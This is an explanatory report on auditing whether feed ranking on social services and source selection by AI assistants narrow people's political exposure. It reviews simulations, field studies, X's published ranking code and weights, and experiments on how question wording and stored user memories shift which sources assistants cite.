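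## How narrowing can build up through new connections and retraining

Comparing Nora's screen with her candidate pool shows how much the ranking narrows her feed at that moment. It misses any narrowing that earlier rankings have already caused in the pool. The X experiment found one way this can happen, since people followed accounts they had met in the ranked feed and kept them. The full loop has four steps:

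1. The ranking puts some links in front of Nora, and she clicks on a few.
2. The service retrains its ranking on those clicks.
3. Nora follows accounts that the service suggests or that she has come across in her feed, and drops others.
4. Her new contacts supply the next pool of links.

The pool can also change while Nora's contacts stay the same. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people learn from ranking which messages spread and gradually change what they post. The paper is a commentary on misinformation, not a measurement, but the same process could affect the variety of what her contacts share.

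### A small loss, repeated

The two loops below use invented numbers. In both, 25% of the political links in Nora's first pool are cross-cutting, and the ranking makes each of them 5% less likely to reach her screen than a like-minded link. Her contacts then change so that each month's pool has the same mix as the previous month's screen. In the second loop, 4% of each new pool also comes from outside, and half of those links are cross-cutting.

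| Month | Pool, no outside links | Screen, no outside links | Pool, with outside links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 24.1% | 25.0% |
| 6 | 20.5% | 19.7% | 25.4% |
| 12 | 15.9% | 15.3% | 25.7% |
| 24 | 9.3% | 8.9% | 26.1% |

In the first loop, an auditor who compared the screen with the pool in any month would find a gap of less than one percentage point. The gap shrinks over time because the pool has fewer cross-cutting links left to lose. The service would always stay within the five-point limit suggested earlier, even as the cross-cutting share of Nora's screen fell by almost two thirds. Real contacts change more slowly. If only a tenth of the pool turned over each month, the same fall would take about ten times as long.

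In the second loop, about three of the 80 political links in Nora's pool are outside links. They might come from a new colleague or from a feed slot that the service fills at random. With half as many, the cross-cutting share would fall to about 16% and level off. Outside links stop the decline only because their mix doesn't depend on what Nora has already seen. If the service picked new accounts because they resembled her existing contacts, those accounts' links would be part of the loop.

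### An audit of Twitter's account suggestions

Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2024), in *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms*, tested the third step on Twitter in late 2022. They opened 20 accounts, each of which first followed one candidate in one of five close US Senate races. Twice a day, half of the accounts followed everyone in Twitter's "Who to Follow" box, usually four to six people. The other half instead followed people chosen by what the researchers call social endorsement. A program looked at the 200 latest tweets from the accounts they followed and picked six people whom those accounts had retweeted, with better odds for those who appeared more often.

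Each test account followed more people over three to eight weeks, until it followed as many as the median real follower of the same candidate, based on a sample of 928 such followers. The accounts never posted or liked anything.

| Measure | First followed | Grown by suggestions | Grown by retweets | Real followers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density | Democrat | 0.18 | 0.07 | – |
| Density | Republican | 0.19 | 0.13 | – |
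| Reciprocity | Democrat | 0.77 | 0.61 | – |
| Reciprocity | Republican | 0.72 | 0.61 | – |
| Contacts on the candidate's side | Democrat | 40.5% | 51.2% | 46.7% |
| Contacts on the candidate's side | Republican | 19.6% | 78.9% | 42.5% |

Density is the proportion of possible connections among an account's contacts that exist, and reciprocity is the proportion of those connections that run both ways. Twitter's suggestions led to denser, more reciprocal circles, but these were less politically uniform than circles grown through retweets.

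A person's contacts can become less uniform without including more people from the other political side. Duskin and colleagues gave a contact a political side if at least 80% of its election-related retweets were of influencers from that side. They counted everyone else as neutral, including people who retweeted no politics, so an account that followed only footballers would have looked less uniform than one that followed politicians. Their index of ties across party lines has the same problem. In five of the six groups, its published value matches a calculation that counts neutral contacts as belonging to the other side. For accounts that started with a Republican and grew by suggestions, 80.4% minus 19.6% gives the published 0.61. Some of the crossing was real, since two of these accounts ended up with more left-leaning contacts than right-leaning ones, but an auditor should still report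 neutral contacts separately.

The accounts that grew by retweets are the more relevant half for social link ranking, because they found new contacts through what their existing contacts had shared. They used the latest tweets rather than a ranked feed, so any uniformity they developed built up without any ranking of links. All of these accounts moved towards neutral at first. Those that had started with a Republican acquired their large right-leaning majorities only later, so an audit that stopped early would have got the direction wrong.

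The study used only twenty accounts, and Twitter suspended one of them. Each account began with a single contact, so a few chance choices in the first days may have shaped everything that followed. Changes to Twitter's data access have since made the study impossible to repeat.

### Why structure and opinion need separate measures

Density depends only on who follows whom. Thirty people on one hospital ward might all follow one another and still disagree about politics. By Granovetter's reasoning, the ward is likely to bring Nora the same news several times over, which an auditor who measured only political side would miss. Measuring only density would miss cases where thirty strangers agree about everything.

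Account suggestions may often tighten people's circles of contacts. In the simulations in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), networks became more cohesive with repeated recommendations, and how quickly this happened depended on the algorithm. This finding is about network structure, so it can't show whether people's contacts also came to agree with them more.

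An audit needs more than one measure of opinion. *Segregation Before Polarization* (Zhao, Sasahara and Chen, 2026) uses three: how far people follow those who agree with them, how similar the opinions around each person are, and how far the whole population has split into camps. In the paper's simulations of 500 users, when the recommender selected posts close to a user's own opinion, people sorted themselves into like-minded groups before the population split. When it selected posts by people whose connections were similar to the user's, the split usually came first. An auditor who tracked only the split would notice the sorting late in the first case. The order depends on the model's rules, under which users move towards opinions near their own and sometimes replace contacts they disagree with.

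### When account suggestions strengthen echo chambers

Nora already has 300 contacts, so the Twitter audit's new accounts are a poor guide to what suggestions would do to her. Cinus, Minici and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of People Recommenders on Echo Chambers and Polarization*, simulated established networks of 400 users with about 5,500 connections. They compared four ways of suggesting accounts:

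- by overlap in connections;
- by personalised PageRank;
- by SALSA, a relative of HITS that Twitter had described using for "Who to Follow";
- by similarity of opinion, as an idealised extreme.

Users who accepted a suggestion dropped an existing contact at random, which kept the number of connections constant. Their opinions also shifted as they interacted. The main measure was the correlation between each user's opinion and the average opinion of that user's contacts.

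All four methods raised this correlation when the homophily setting was above 0.5 and the separation setting was below 0.3, meaning the network was not yet divided. When homophily started below 0.5, the three methods that used only connections had little effect on the correlation or slightly reduced it. In networks already divided into communities, personalised PageRank and SALSA could reduce it because they sometimes suggested people from further away.

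In this model, the homophily setting is the chance that a user holds the typical opinion of their community instead of a random one, so 0.5 is not a danger threshold for the share of a person's contacts who are like-minded. In the networks where all four methods strengthened echo chambers, many connections ran between communities, so a user could agree with their community and still have many contacts who disagreed.

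The increases were also small unless users were more likely to drop contacts they disagreed with. With homophily at 0.8 and separation at 0.05, personalised PageRank raised the correlation by 0.02 under one model of opinion change and 0.08 under the other. With selective dropping, the increases were 0.42 and 0.76, and they were still 0.38 and 0.64 when homophily was 0.2. Nobody dropped contacts in the comparison runs, which had no recommender, so these larger figures combine the effect of suggestions with the effect of users' own choices about whom to drop. An audit that records only new contacts would miss the part of this process that comes from dropping contacts.

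Replacing even a small proportion of the suggestions with random accounts reversed the increase, much as outside links stopped the decline in Nora's pool. Cinus and colleagues acknowledge that they did not quantitatively compare their results with real networks.

### Retraining on past choices

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, simulated the retraining step for shopping and music, starting from real records of 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 users of the music service Last.fm. Over 24 simulated months, users took some items from a list of 20 recommendations and chose the rest from popular items, their own past choices and unfamiliar items. Eight recommenders were retrained every month on these choices.

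Each person's choices can become more varied while different people's choices become more alike. After two years, users who relied more on recommendations generally spread their choices more evenly, clearly for music and only mildly for shopping. Amazon customers as a group, however, concentrated on fewer products. Under one recommender, the Gini coefficient for all purchases rose from 0.71 when nobody used recommendations to 0.95 when everybody always did. Under three recommenders, the average overlap between two customers' purchases more than doubled.

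Following the same users month by month gave a different result. Each user's choices became less even over time, however much that user relied on recommendations, including in runs where nobody used them. Recommendations therefore cannot be the whole explanation. The simulated users often returned to earlier choices, and the Gini coefficient covered their whole history, so repeat purchases may have raised it as the history grew. An auditor who watched only people with recommendations would have blamed the recommender for a decline in evenness that also happened without it.

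Barlacchi and colleagues tested the recommenders' accuracy on a month of real records and took each user's daily number of choices from the data. They did not compare the simulated choices with what people actually chose over those two years. Their users had no contacts, so the results can't be applied directly to a social feed.

### Mixing contacts' links with the algorithm's choices

Retraining doesn't always narrow a feed, because the algorithm may know of interests that a user's contacts don't share. In another invented example, 80% of the links from Nora's contacts are about health and 20% about sport, while the algorithm would show her 10% health and 90% sport. The feed is split evenly between health and sport when about 43% of it comes from the algorithm. Once the algorithm supplies more than about 86%, the feed is less balanced than her contacts' links alone.

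Wang and Chang (2026), in *Modest Algorithmic Mediation can Maximize Topical Diversity in Hybrid Human-AI Systems*, simulated the sharing of posts on 21 topics. Users' reposts retrained the algorithm and also reached their followers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the variety of what users reposted was 0.57 with no algorithm. It peaked at 0.61 when the algorithm supplied about 12% of posts, returned to 0.57 at about 35%, and fell to 0.36 when the algorithm supplied all posts.

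Wang and Chang compared the model with the records of 18,076 Twitter users who retweeted members of Congress in every year from 2014 to 2018. The average entropy of these users' topics rose from 0.84 to 1.31 by 2017 and then levelled off. Because Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, they set the algorithm's share to zero for 2014 and 2015, then looked for the later values that best reproduced the changes in average entropy and in inequality between users. The best-fitting value for 2018 was about 50%.

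That 50% comes from a fitted model, and nobody observed what these users saw. Over the same years, the average user's retweets rose from 13 a year to 43, which raises entropy by itself, and 2016 was an election year. Wang and Chang acknowledge that they cannot separate these causes.

For social link ranking, the more serious limitation is that the model's contacts are fixed, random and no more alike in their interests than strangers. The model therefore leaves out homophily, people's tendency to connect with others like them, which might make contacts' links narrow. Wang and Chang expect the best mix to change when contacts share interests, so a service shouldn't adopt 12% as a target.

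### Separating what people see from what they repost

Repost records mix what the service showed a user with what the user chose to pass on, and an auditor wants to separate the two. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) models them as two stages. In the first, a user sees more from sources that post often and from those that similar users have retweeted. In the second, the user retweets a source with a probability that depends on past retweets. Six adjustable numbers control the two stages.

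The researchers fitted these six numbers to each month of Italian Twitter data from 2018 to 2022, covering several thousand active users and between 75 and 90 news outlets and politicians at a time. In 54 of 55 months, the model matched the actual retweets more closely than the previous month's retweets did. The exception was March 2020, when Italy's first lockdown began. Because the researchers chose the numbers using the same month's retweets, this shows how well the model fits the data, not how well it predicts. Simulated and real values correlated at 0.85 for the variety of sources each user retweeted, but only 0.61 for how far the sources' audiences divided into separate groups.

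They then simulated a chronological feed. It increased variety in every run, by the equivalent of about one more source per user. It also reduced the division between audiences in every run when all users had it, and in 86% of runs when only 10% did.

The model cannot show how these effects would build up. Each simulated month starts from the real data for the month before, so no effect carries over. Simulated users can stop retweeting a source but never start retweeting a new one, which rules out the lasting follows seen on X. The "chronological feed" contains only sources the user retweeted in the previous month. Pisani and colleagues inferred exposure entirely from retweets, so their data could not confirm that Twitter's ranking worked as the first stage assumes.

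### What a repeated audit should record

An auditor can avoid many of these assumptions by observing the same accounts every month for a year or so. Each round should record:

- the contacts gained and lost since the last round and, where possible, whether each new one came from a suggestion, a contact's post or a search;
- the candidate pool, including links with no political side;
- the ranked feed, with the position of every link;
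- what the user clicked.

The audit also needs a control group whose contacts stay fixed. Test accounts can stop following new people. Volunteers are unlikely to agree to that for a year, but the auditor can keep collecting posts from the contacts each volunteer had at the start and compare them with posts from the volunteer's current contacts. Both sets of posts come from the same month, so a change in the news affects both.

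Holding contacts fixed shows how much changing contacts matters, but not whether the ranking caused those changes. The Twitter accounts that grew by retweets became one-sided even without a ranked feed. Another group should therefore be free to change contacts but see links in random order. If the auditor assigns people to the ranked or random order by chance, a growing difference between the two groups' pools is evidence that the ranking is changing whom people follow.

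To isolate the effect of retraining, the auditor can open a new test account each month and have it follow the same people as an older one. The two accounts have the same in-network pool, so a consistent difference between their feeds probably comes from the older account's age and click history. None of these groups can isolate the effect Clementson describes, because they all receive links from people who have adapted their posts to the ranking.

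The failure limit should apply to the accumulated change as well as to each month's gap. In the first illustration, the cross-cutting share of political links on Nora's screen is never more than one point below the share in that month's pool. But by the seventh month it is more than five points below 24.1%, the share she would have seen every month if her contacts had stayed fixed.

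## Applying the findings to feeds that rank by predicted engagement

Most of the evidence on homophily and ranking comes from links that people's contacts shared. Many large services now use engagement ranking, which orders items by the predicted chance that the user will click, like, reply or keep watching, and they fill part of the feed with posts from strangers. The older findings apply directly to such a feed only if four conditions hold:

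1. The items are links.
2. The candidates come from the user's contacts.
3. The contacts resemble the user on the attribute the audit measures.
4. An item's score rises with the number of contacts who shared it.

The first condition matters because most of the studies scored links by their outlet or audience, and a friend's holiday video has no outlet. Without the second, homophily among contacts cannot directly affect the candidate pool. Whether the third holds depends on the attribute. Nora's contacts may resemble her in occupation and politics but be no more likely than anyone else to support her football team. The fourth condition let a simple count push cross-cutting links out of all five slots in the ten-contact example.

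| Feed | Items are links | Candidates come from contacts | Score rises with the number of sharers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sill's default list | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Friends' links on Facebook, 2014 | Yes | Yes | Possibly, among many other signals |
| Facebook and Instagram today | Some | Some | Unknown |
| X's For You feed | Some | Some | Not through any published weight |
| X's Following feed | Some | Yes | No, the newest posts come first |

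The table has no column for the third condition because an auditor has to check it for each group of users. Of these feeds, only the link reader clearly meets the other three conditions.

### How much of the feed friends still supply

During an American antitrust trial in April 2025, Meta reported that people spent 17% of their time on Facebook viewing friends' posts, down from 22% two years earlier. On Instagram the figure had fallen from 11% to 7%. Reactions to news organisations' posts on Facebook also fell sharply between 2021 and 2024.

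The 2015 Facebook study's findings may still hold for friends' links, but those links now make up less of what people see. In that study, ranking lowered the cross-cutting share of links from liberals' friends by about 1.5 percentage points. If friends supply 17% of a feed and nothing else changes, the same effect lowers the share across the whole feed by 0.17 × 1.5, or about a quarter of a point. The same calculation shrinks the 21-point gap between friends' links and random links to 3.6 points. These estimates are rough because share of time is not the same as share of posts, and friends may supply more of the political links than of everything else.

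The other 83% can still reflect homophily. A service that picks strangers' posts because similar users liked them may show Nora much the same material as her contacts would have, even though none of them shared it. *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a list of topics that Instagram first fills in from users' activity in the app, and that users can edit to influence what they see. An auditor could give two test accounts the same contacts but different topic lists, to see how much of the feed depends on each.

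### Following one post through X's code

X has published more of its ranking code than its large rivals have. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) audited the September 2025 release, which has about 615,000 lines. They started with the code that assembles the For You feed and traced each decision back towards its source until they reached something X had not released.

They also checked whether the live feed could run each piece of code. In 2023, a stranger's post usually appeared only if someone in the user's network had liked it or followed its author, but authors who paid for verification were exempt. That exemption remains only in code that the 2025 feed no longer runs. An auditor who searched the files for rules about contacts could easily have reported it as current.

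In the 2025 code, a post reaches the screen as follows:

1. The system gathers about 1,700 candidates, some from accounts the user follows and the rest from about 35 out-of-network sources.
2. It removes posts that are more than 48 hours old or that the user has already seen.
3. A model predicts the chance of 15 kinds of engagement, and the system adds these up using a weight for each.
4. It multiplies the score of an out-of-network post by 0.75, and that of a reply by another 0.75.
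5. It applies further filters, then mixes the remaining posts with advertisements and suggested accounts.

With a factor of 0.75, a stranger's post must score a third higher than a contact's to tie with it. A stranger's reply, with a factor of 0.5625, must score 78% higher than a contact's original post. These are the code's default values, which X can override in the live system. The factor also doesn't show how much of the feed comes from contacts. If strangers' posts typically scored twice as high before the reduction, they would still fill most of the feed.

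Contacts also influence the ranking indirectly. The code calculates a reputation score for each account using PageRank over the network of who follows whom, and passes it to the ranking model. It also sorts about 20 million accounts into 145,000 communities and uses the similarity between a user and a post to find and rank candidates. According to YouMind's *I Ran X's Open-Source Algorithm and Found 7 Variables Creators Can Control*, a guide for people who post on X, code from May 2026 also measures the overlap between the accounts a user follows and those an author follows. If Nora follows 300 accounts, an author follows 500, and 100 are the same, they share 100 of the 700 accounts that either of them follows, an overlap of 14%. A model that learned to favour high overlap would show Nora strangers who follow many of the same accounts she does.

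X has already selected the out-of-network candidates to suit the user, so the candidate pool is a less neutral comparison than it was for friends' links. Random draws from the 1,700 candidates test only the final ranking. To test the earlier selection as well, an auditor needs a sample of recent posts from across the service.

### Grok and the 13 dead ends

Grok is the AI model from Elon Musk's xAI. In the 2025 code, it can attach 13 labels and scores to each post for such things as spam, violence, low quality and political inclination. This labeling is off by default, and outsiders cannot tell whether X has turned it on. Four filters can use the labels to remove posts, and some labels also go to the ranking model.

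According to a comment in the code, the political label is for metrics only, and Bekavac and Mayer found no filter, score or model input in the release that used the label. But the code can log how many left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral posts each user receives, if X switches the logging on. That log would be one of the most useful records an auditor of political narrowing could request under Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act. The auditor would also need Grok's definitions of left and right, which X has not released.

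Bekavac and Mayer counted 13 dead ends in X's published code, where code that runs depends on something X didn't release. The missing pieces include both ranking models, the instructions and definitions behind Grok's labels, the real values of 30 ranking weights, and the switches that determine which parts run. All 30 weights are set to zero in the published code, so it shows which kinds of engagement X predicts but not which ones raise a post's ranking.

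### Later releases and what they add

In January 2026 X published a rewritten system in a separate repository, which Bekavac and Mayer did not examine. X (2026) describes a feed that combines posts from followed accounts with posts from others and ranks them with a model adapted from Grok-1, an earlier version of Grok. heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* explains that the model uses each user's history of likes, replies, viewing time, blocks and mutes. Researchers at a German media institute doubted that the release would clarify much, partly because Grok's role in ranking remained unclear (Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*).

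A release on 13 August 2026 supplied working weights. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), lists them:

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link to share it | 20 |
| Replying, quoting, or sending by private message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Opening an outside link | 0.2 |
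| Tapping "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

X multiplies each weight by the chance that this user will take the action, not by the number of people who have taken it. The large negative weights partly reflect how rarely people take those actions; on average, a report is more than a thousand times less likely than a like. The weight for opening an outside link is one twenty-fifth of the weight for replying, so a post likely to get Nora to read an article scores far less than one equally likely to get her to argue in the replies.

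The August code keeps the 0.75 factor for strangers. It also has two rules that favour variety. The first counts each further post by the same author half as much as the one before, down to a quarter, and the second separates similar posts at a later step. Neither rule would widen a feed in which ten different authors make the same political point in different ways.

| Question about contacts | What the published code shows |
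|---|---|
| Do contacts' posts have a source of their own? | Yes |
| Do strangers' posts start at a disadvantage? | Yes, a factor of 0.75 |
| Does the number of contacts who shared a post have its own weight? | None appears among the weights Antipov lists |
| Has the model learned to favour posts that many contacts shared? | Unknown without the trained model |
| What proportion of a user's screen comes from contacts? | Unknown without observing the feed |

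The last two questions remain open because the trained model is still secret. *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the August code, also lists Grok's instructions and the record of who follows whom as absent. An auditor can investigate the fourth question from outside by comparing the feed positions of posts that several of a user's contacts reposted with those of similar posts that only one contact reposted.

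The weights also change quickly. Mick, an X user who reads each release with the help of the AI model Claude, reports in the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that by December the weight for "not interested" had gone from −43.2 to −55.72. The weight for a like had risen to 0.708, so the penalty was larger in points but equaled 79 likes instead of 86. A predicted reply between two people who follow each other was now worth 20 points. If Mick has read the code correctly, this gives contacts more influence than they had in August, and most of it goes to those the user already talks to. An audit that ran from August to December would have covered several different ranking rules.

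### When ranking brings in the other side's worst posts

Ranking by predicted engagement can show people too much they disagree with, because people also reply to posts that make them angry. This is the opposite of the worry about homophily, which is that people will see too much they agree with.

Suppose a colleague of Nora's posts an article that she has an 8% chance of liking and a 0.5% chance of replying to. With the August weights, it scores 0.08 × 0.5 + 0.005 × 5 = 0.065. A stranger from the other political side posts an insult about nurses, which she has a 0.5% chance of liking and a 4% chance of replying to. The insult scores 0.0025 + 0.2 = 0.2025, which the reduction for strangers lowers to 0.152, still more than twice the article's score. It would lose its lead if the model predicted a chance of about 0.27% or higher that Nora would tap "not interested". The ranking therefore depends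 largely on whether she usually replies to such posts or dismisses them.

Two studies of the live service found this kind of effect. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's engagement ranking with a chronological feed. According to Bekavac and Mayer's summary of the experiment, engagement ranking amplified emotionally charged posts that were hostile to the other side.

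The second, a Stanford-led study, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in August 2026. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *斯坦福大学研究* (2026), reports that 715 American X users answered a survey about their basic values and installed a browser extension that recorded their For You and Following feeds. The researchers compared the recommended posts with each user's values and found that the algorithm tended to promote posts that conflicted with those values.

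Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) proposes that the mismatch arises because X's system "mistakes outrage for interest". Ziv Epstein, one of the researchers, said that the algorithm learns from reactions that are fairly rare but strong. Petrova (2026) writes more cautiously in *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* that users' replies to posts they dislike may drive the mismatch. To test the explanation directly, X would have to set the weight for replies to zero for a random half of users and see whether the mismatch shrank.

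Gault (2026) reports in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* that the effect was larger for Democrats. Democrats may argue more with posts they dislike, but they may also see more of them. In the audit that used AI agents, X's ranked feed favoured right-leaning posts for agents on both sides. Comparing For You with Following does not isolate the effect of ranking in either study.

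Content that conflicts with a user's values is also different from cross-cutting content. A rude post by a Republican might conflict with the values of another Republican who cares a great deal about courtesy, while a Democrat's post about looking after elderly parents might fit that same user's values well. An auditor therefore can't use the study to determine how far For You raised the cross-cutting share.

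X may have changed the behaviour since. 凤凰网 reports that Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said the company cut the amount of such material it recommends by an order of magnitude after the results came out. Mick adds that X now labels posts written to attract replies, and that these posts may no longer earn points for predicted replies, although the setting that controls this is not in the public code. Neither account includes measurements of what users see, so repeating the study would be the best check.

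### Why a higher cross-cutting share can mislead

An audit that counts only political sides could score this failure as an improvement. The table uses invented numbers for 20 political posts in each of two feeds.

| Kind of political post | Chronological feed | Engagement-ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| From Nora's side, civil | 12 | 6 |
| From Nora's side, attacking the other side | 3 | 4 |
| From the other side, civil | 4 | 3 |
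| From the other side, attacking Nora's side | 1 | 7 |

The cross-cutting share doubles from 25% to 50%, which would put an index of political balance at its maximum. But Nora sees fewer civil posts from the other side than before, and the number of attacks rises from 4 to 11, so she learns less about what her opponents think and hears more from the angriest of them.

The case in the second row is easy to miss. When people on Nora's side repost an opponent's stupidest remark to mock it, a measure based on who shared the post counts the post as like-minded, even though her impression of the other side comes partly from such posts. An auditor should therefore record whom a post attacks as well as which side shared it.

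The same mistake can make a good change look bad. If the service removed the seven attacks from the other side without replacing them, the cross-cutting share would fall from 50% to 3 out of 13, or 23%, and an audit with a five-point limit would report severe narrowing. Yet such a change may be desirable, because in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment on X, people who saw fewer hostile political posts felt slightly warmer towards the other party. Auditors could set one limit for the number of civil cross-cutting posts and another for the share of hostile posts from either side. They would then need a definition of hostility that does not treat every strong criticism as an attack.

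### Chronological feeds by default

Hostile posts are one reason governments are interested in turning ranking off. Hutchinson (2026), in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, reports that the Australian government is going ahead with a plan to make algorithmic sorting opt-in. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer a feed without profiling, but it lets them keep the ranked feed as the default, which the Australian plan would not.

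A chronological feed of followed accounts stops ranking posts higher because they are predicted to start arguments. It doesn't change who people's contacts are, and in the 2015 Facebook study contacts accounted for most of the narrowing among liberals. Showing liberals everything their friends had shared would have closed only 1.5 points of the 22.5-point gap between random links and the links on their screens. For conservatives, it would have closed about 1.2 of 6.2 points.

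The effect could be larger on a service that now adds strangers' posts, because switching to a feed of followed accounts would remove those posts too. Nora would no longer see the stranger who insults nurses, but she would also miss any stranger's article that none of her contacts would have shared. In the 2020 Facebook experiment, chronological order reduced uncivil content but raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources. A new default also would not remove the accounts that people had followed because of the ranking, as the X field experiment showed.

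Much depends on how many people turn ranking back on. Hutchinson notes that Meta and other companies have long said that users claim to prefer unranked feeds but engage less with them. Hutchinson suggests that less scrolling might itself be a benefit. People would also see fewer posts of every kind, so an auditor should report both the number of civil cross-cutting posts people see in a day and their share of all posts seen.

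If Australia makes the change, auditors will have a chance to measure how a default affects a whole country. A sound design compares everyone before and after the change, with users in a similar country as a control for events in the news. Comparing people who keep the chronological feed with people who opt back into ranking is less reliable, because the two groups will differ in age, interests and patience. Suppose turning ranking off raises the cross-cutting share by five points, but 70% of users turn it back on. If the effect is the same for everyone, the national average will rise by only 1.5 points, and detecting that takes about 11 times as many users as detecting five. The auditor should start recording feeds before the default changes, because nobody can reconstruct the earlier screens afterwards.

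## Applying the findings to AI assistants that choose sources

Nora asks an AI assistant whether the new budget will cut hospital funding. Instead of 30 links, she gets three paragraphs and five links. The assistant chose those five from the whole web, so an auditor can still ask whether they are narrower than what she would otherwise have found. But in most cases Nora's contacts had no part in the choice, so the auditor has to look for other causes of any narrowing.

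### From a question to a link

| Step | What happens | Could contacts have an effect? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Question | Nora types a question | Only through what she has heard from them |
| 2. Context | The service may add saved facts about her and information from accounts she has connected | Yes, if those accounts hold contacts' messages or posts |
| 3. Search query | A language model turns the question and context into one or more searches | Yes, through the added context |
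| 4. Retrieval | A search engine returns matching pages | Only if it searches a social network or considers who shared a page |
| 5. Selection | The model opens some of the pages and picks which to use | Yes, through the added context |
| 6. Summary | The model writes an answer and attaches links | Yes, through the added context |

The second and third steps are the least visible to users. According to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*, information in a conversation "may help formulate a search", and ChatGPT can use saved memories and connected apps in its answers.

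An AI assistant's answer can link to sites that are missing from the top search results. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) sent Google 55,393 trending searches and recorded the AI summaries that sometimes appear above the results. Nearly 30% of the websites those summaries cited were missing from the first page of ordinary results. An auditor who assumes the assistant chose only from that page will therefore miss some of the candidate links.

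Nora will also read the summary far more often than the pages it cites, so a count of links covers only part of what an assistant exposes her to. *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center study in which people clicked on a source inside Google's AI summary in only 1% of visits.

If Nora has connected no accounts, ordinary AI search meets only the first of the four conditions from the previous section, that the items are links. An audit should then look for a cause other than homophily among her contacts. Huang and colleagues found that posts from social networks made up 8.5% of the citations in Google's AI summaries, but 0.1% of those from an OpenAI model with web search. But the people who post on a forum such as Reddit are usually strangers to the user.

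### The wording of the question

People may ask an assistant more one-sided questions than they would type into a search box. In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) asked 115 Americans to research a contested topic, such as student debt relief, and write a short essay. Some used a conventional search page, and others used a chat system built on GPT-4. Both systems drew on the same 47 documents per topic, which represented the two sides about equally.

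For each person, the researchers subtracted the percentage of queries that went against the person's existing view from the percentage that fitted it. The average difference was 1.5 percentage points with conventional search and 15 to 16 points with the chat system, whether or not it showed its sources. People made about three and a half queries each, so 15 points is roughly half a query per person.

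The essays were equally one-sided in all the groups, and people's stated attitudes did not change. Afterwards, however, the chat users showed a stronger preference for an article that agreed with them over one that disagreed. In a second experiment, the researchers biased the chat system towards some users' views and against others'. The difference in queries was 15.6 points with a neutral system and 42.9 points with the system biased towards users' views. With the system biased against users' views, it was 12.3 points, which was not significantly lower than with the neutral system.

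These experiments measured what people asked, not how varied their sources were, and they used a 2023 model. Later work suggests that the wording matters at several steps:

- *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) reports that people exploring a catalogue of live events through an AI chat saw a narrower part of it, and more often asked for events it did not contain.
- *Framing the Narrative* (2026) swapped politically loaded terms in otherwise identical questions. The models' answers moved towards the side that each term signalled.
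- *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) planted a wrong assumption before AI models began to search. Accuracy fell by as much as 43.5 percentage points, although the effect varied widely. Some models retrieved less of the contrary evidence, one tended not to open it, and others opened it but still answered wrongly.

The test's search engine may explain some of the retrieval failures in the last result. It matched words, so a query that repeated the user's phrase would find pages from the side that uses that phrase, even if the model had no preference.

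Wording can also affect whether an AI answer appears. Google showed an AI summary for 64.7% of the searches that Xu and colleagues phrased as questions, compared with 13.7% of all their searches.

An audit that sends the same question from every account cannot show whether the way people word their questions affects which sources the assistant chooses. To test this, the auditor could ask volunteers from both political sides to write their own question about hospital funding, then submit all the questions from one account with no history. Any difference in sources between the two sides' questions would come from the wording or from chance.

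### What the assistant remembers about the user

A single sentence in an AI assistant's memory can change which sources it cites. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, tested this with six models from OpenAI and Anthropic and five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. For each question, a mock search tool always returned the same ten articles: three from left-leaning publishers, three from centrist ones, three from right-leaning ones, and one that promoted a false claim or conspiracy theory. Hagar added one short memory at a time and repeated every combination ten times, for a total of 3,000 runs.

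The balance score in the table covers the first three articles cited, or all of them if there are fewer than three. It is the number of right-leaning articles minus the number of left-leaning ones, divided by the number of articles covered. Brackets mark changes that could be due to chance.

| Memory about the user | Change compared with no memory |
|---|---|
| Likes to read a named left-leaning publisher | Publisher among the first three citations in 33 more answers per 100 |
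| Likes to read a named centrist publisher | 33 more per 100 |
| Likes to read a named right-leaning publisher | 39 more per 100 |
| Identifies as a Republican | Balance +0.125 |
| Identifies as a Democrat | Balance (−0.035) |
| Distrusts mainstream media and has a theory about the election's integrity | Balance +0.123; false-claim article cited in 6.3 more answers per 100 |
| Works as a professor | Balance (−0.04) |
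| Works as an estate agent | Balance (−0.03) |

A shift of 0.125 amounts to replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in about a fifth of answers. Whether that counts as narrowing depends on the measure. Without any memory, all six models leaned left, and the one that leaned furthest scored −0.36. Telling it that the user was a Republican moved its score by 0.24, to about −0.12. The sources became more evenly balanced, but a Republican would have seen a smaller share of cross-cutting (left-leaning) ones.

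The averages combine models that behaved very differently. With the memory about distrust, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cited the false-claim article in 54% of answers, up from 24%. OpenAI's three models never cited it under any condition. An answer may link to a claim in order to reject it, so a citation is not necessarily an endorsement.

Hagar used an open-source agent rather than a commercial product. He kept the search results the same, so the experiment isolates the effect of memory after retrieval. In a live assistant, memory could also change the search query, which might strengthen or weaken the effect.

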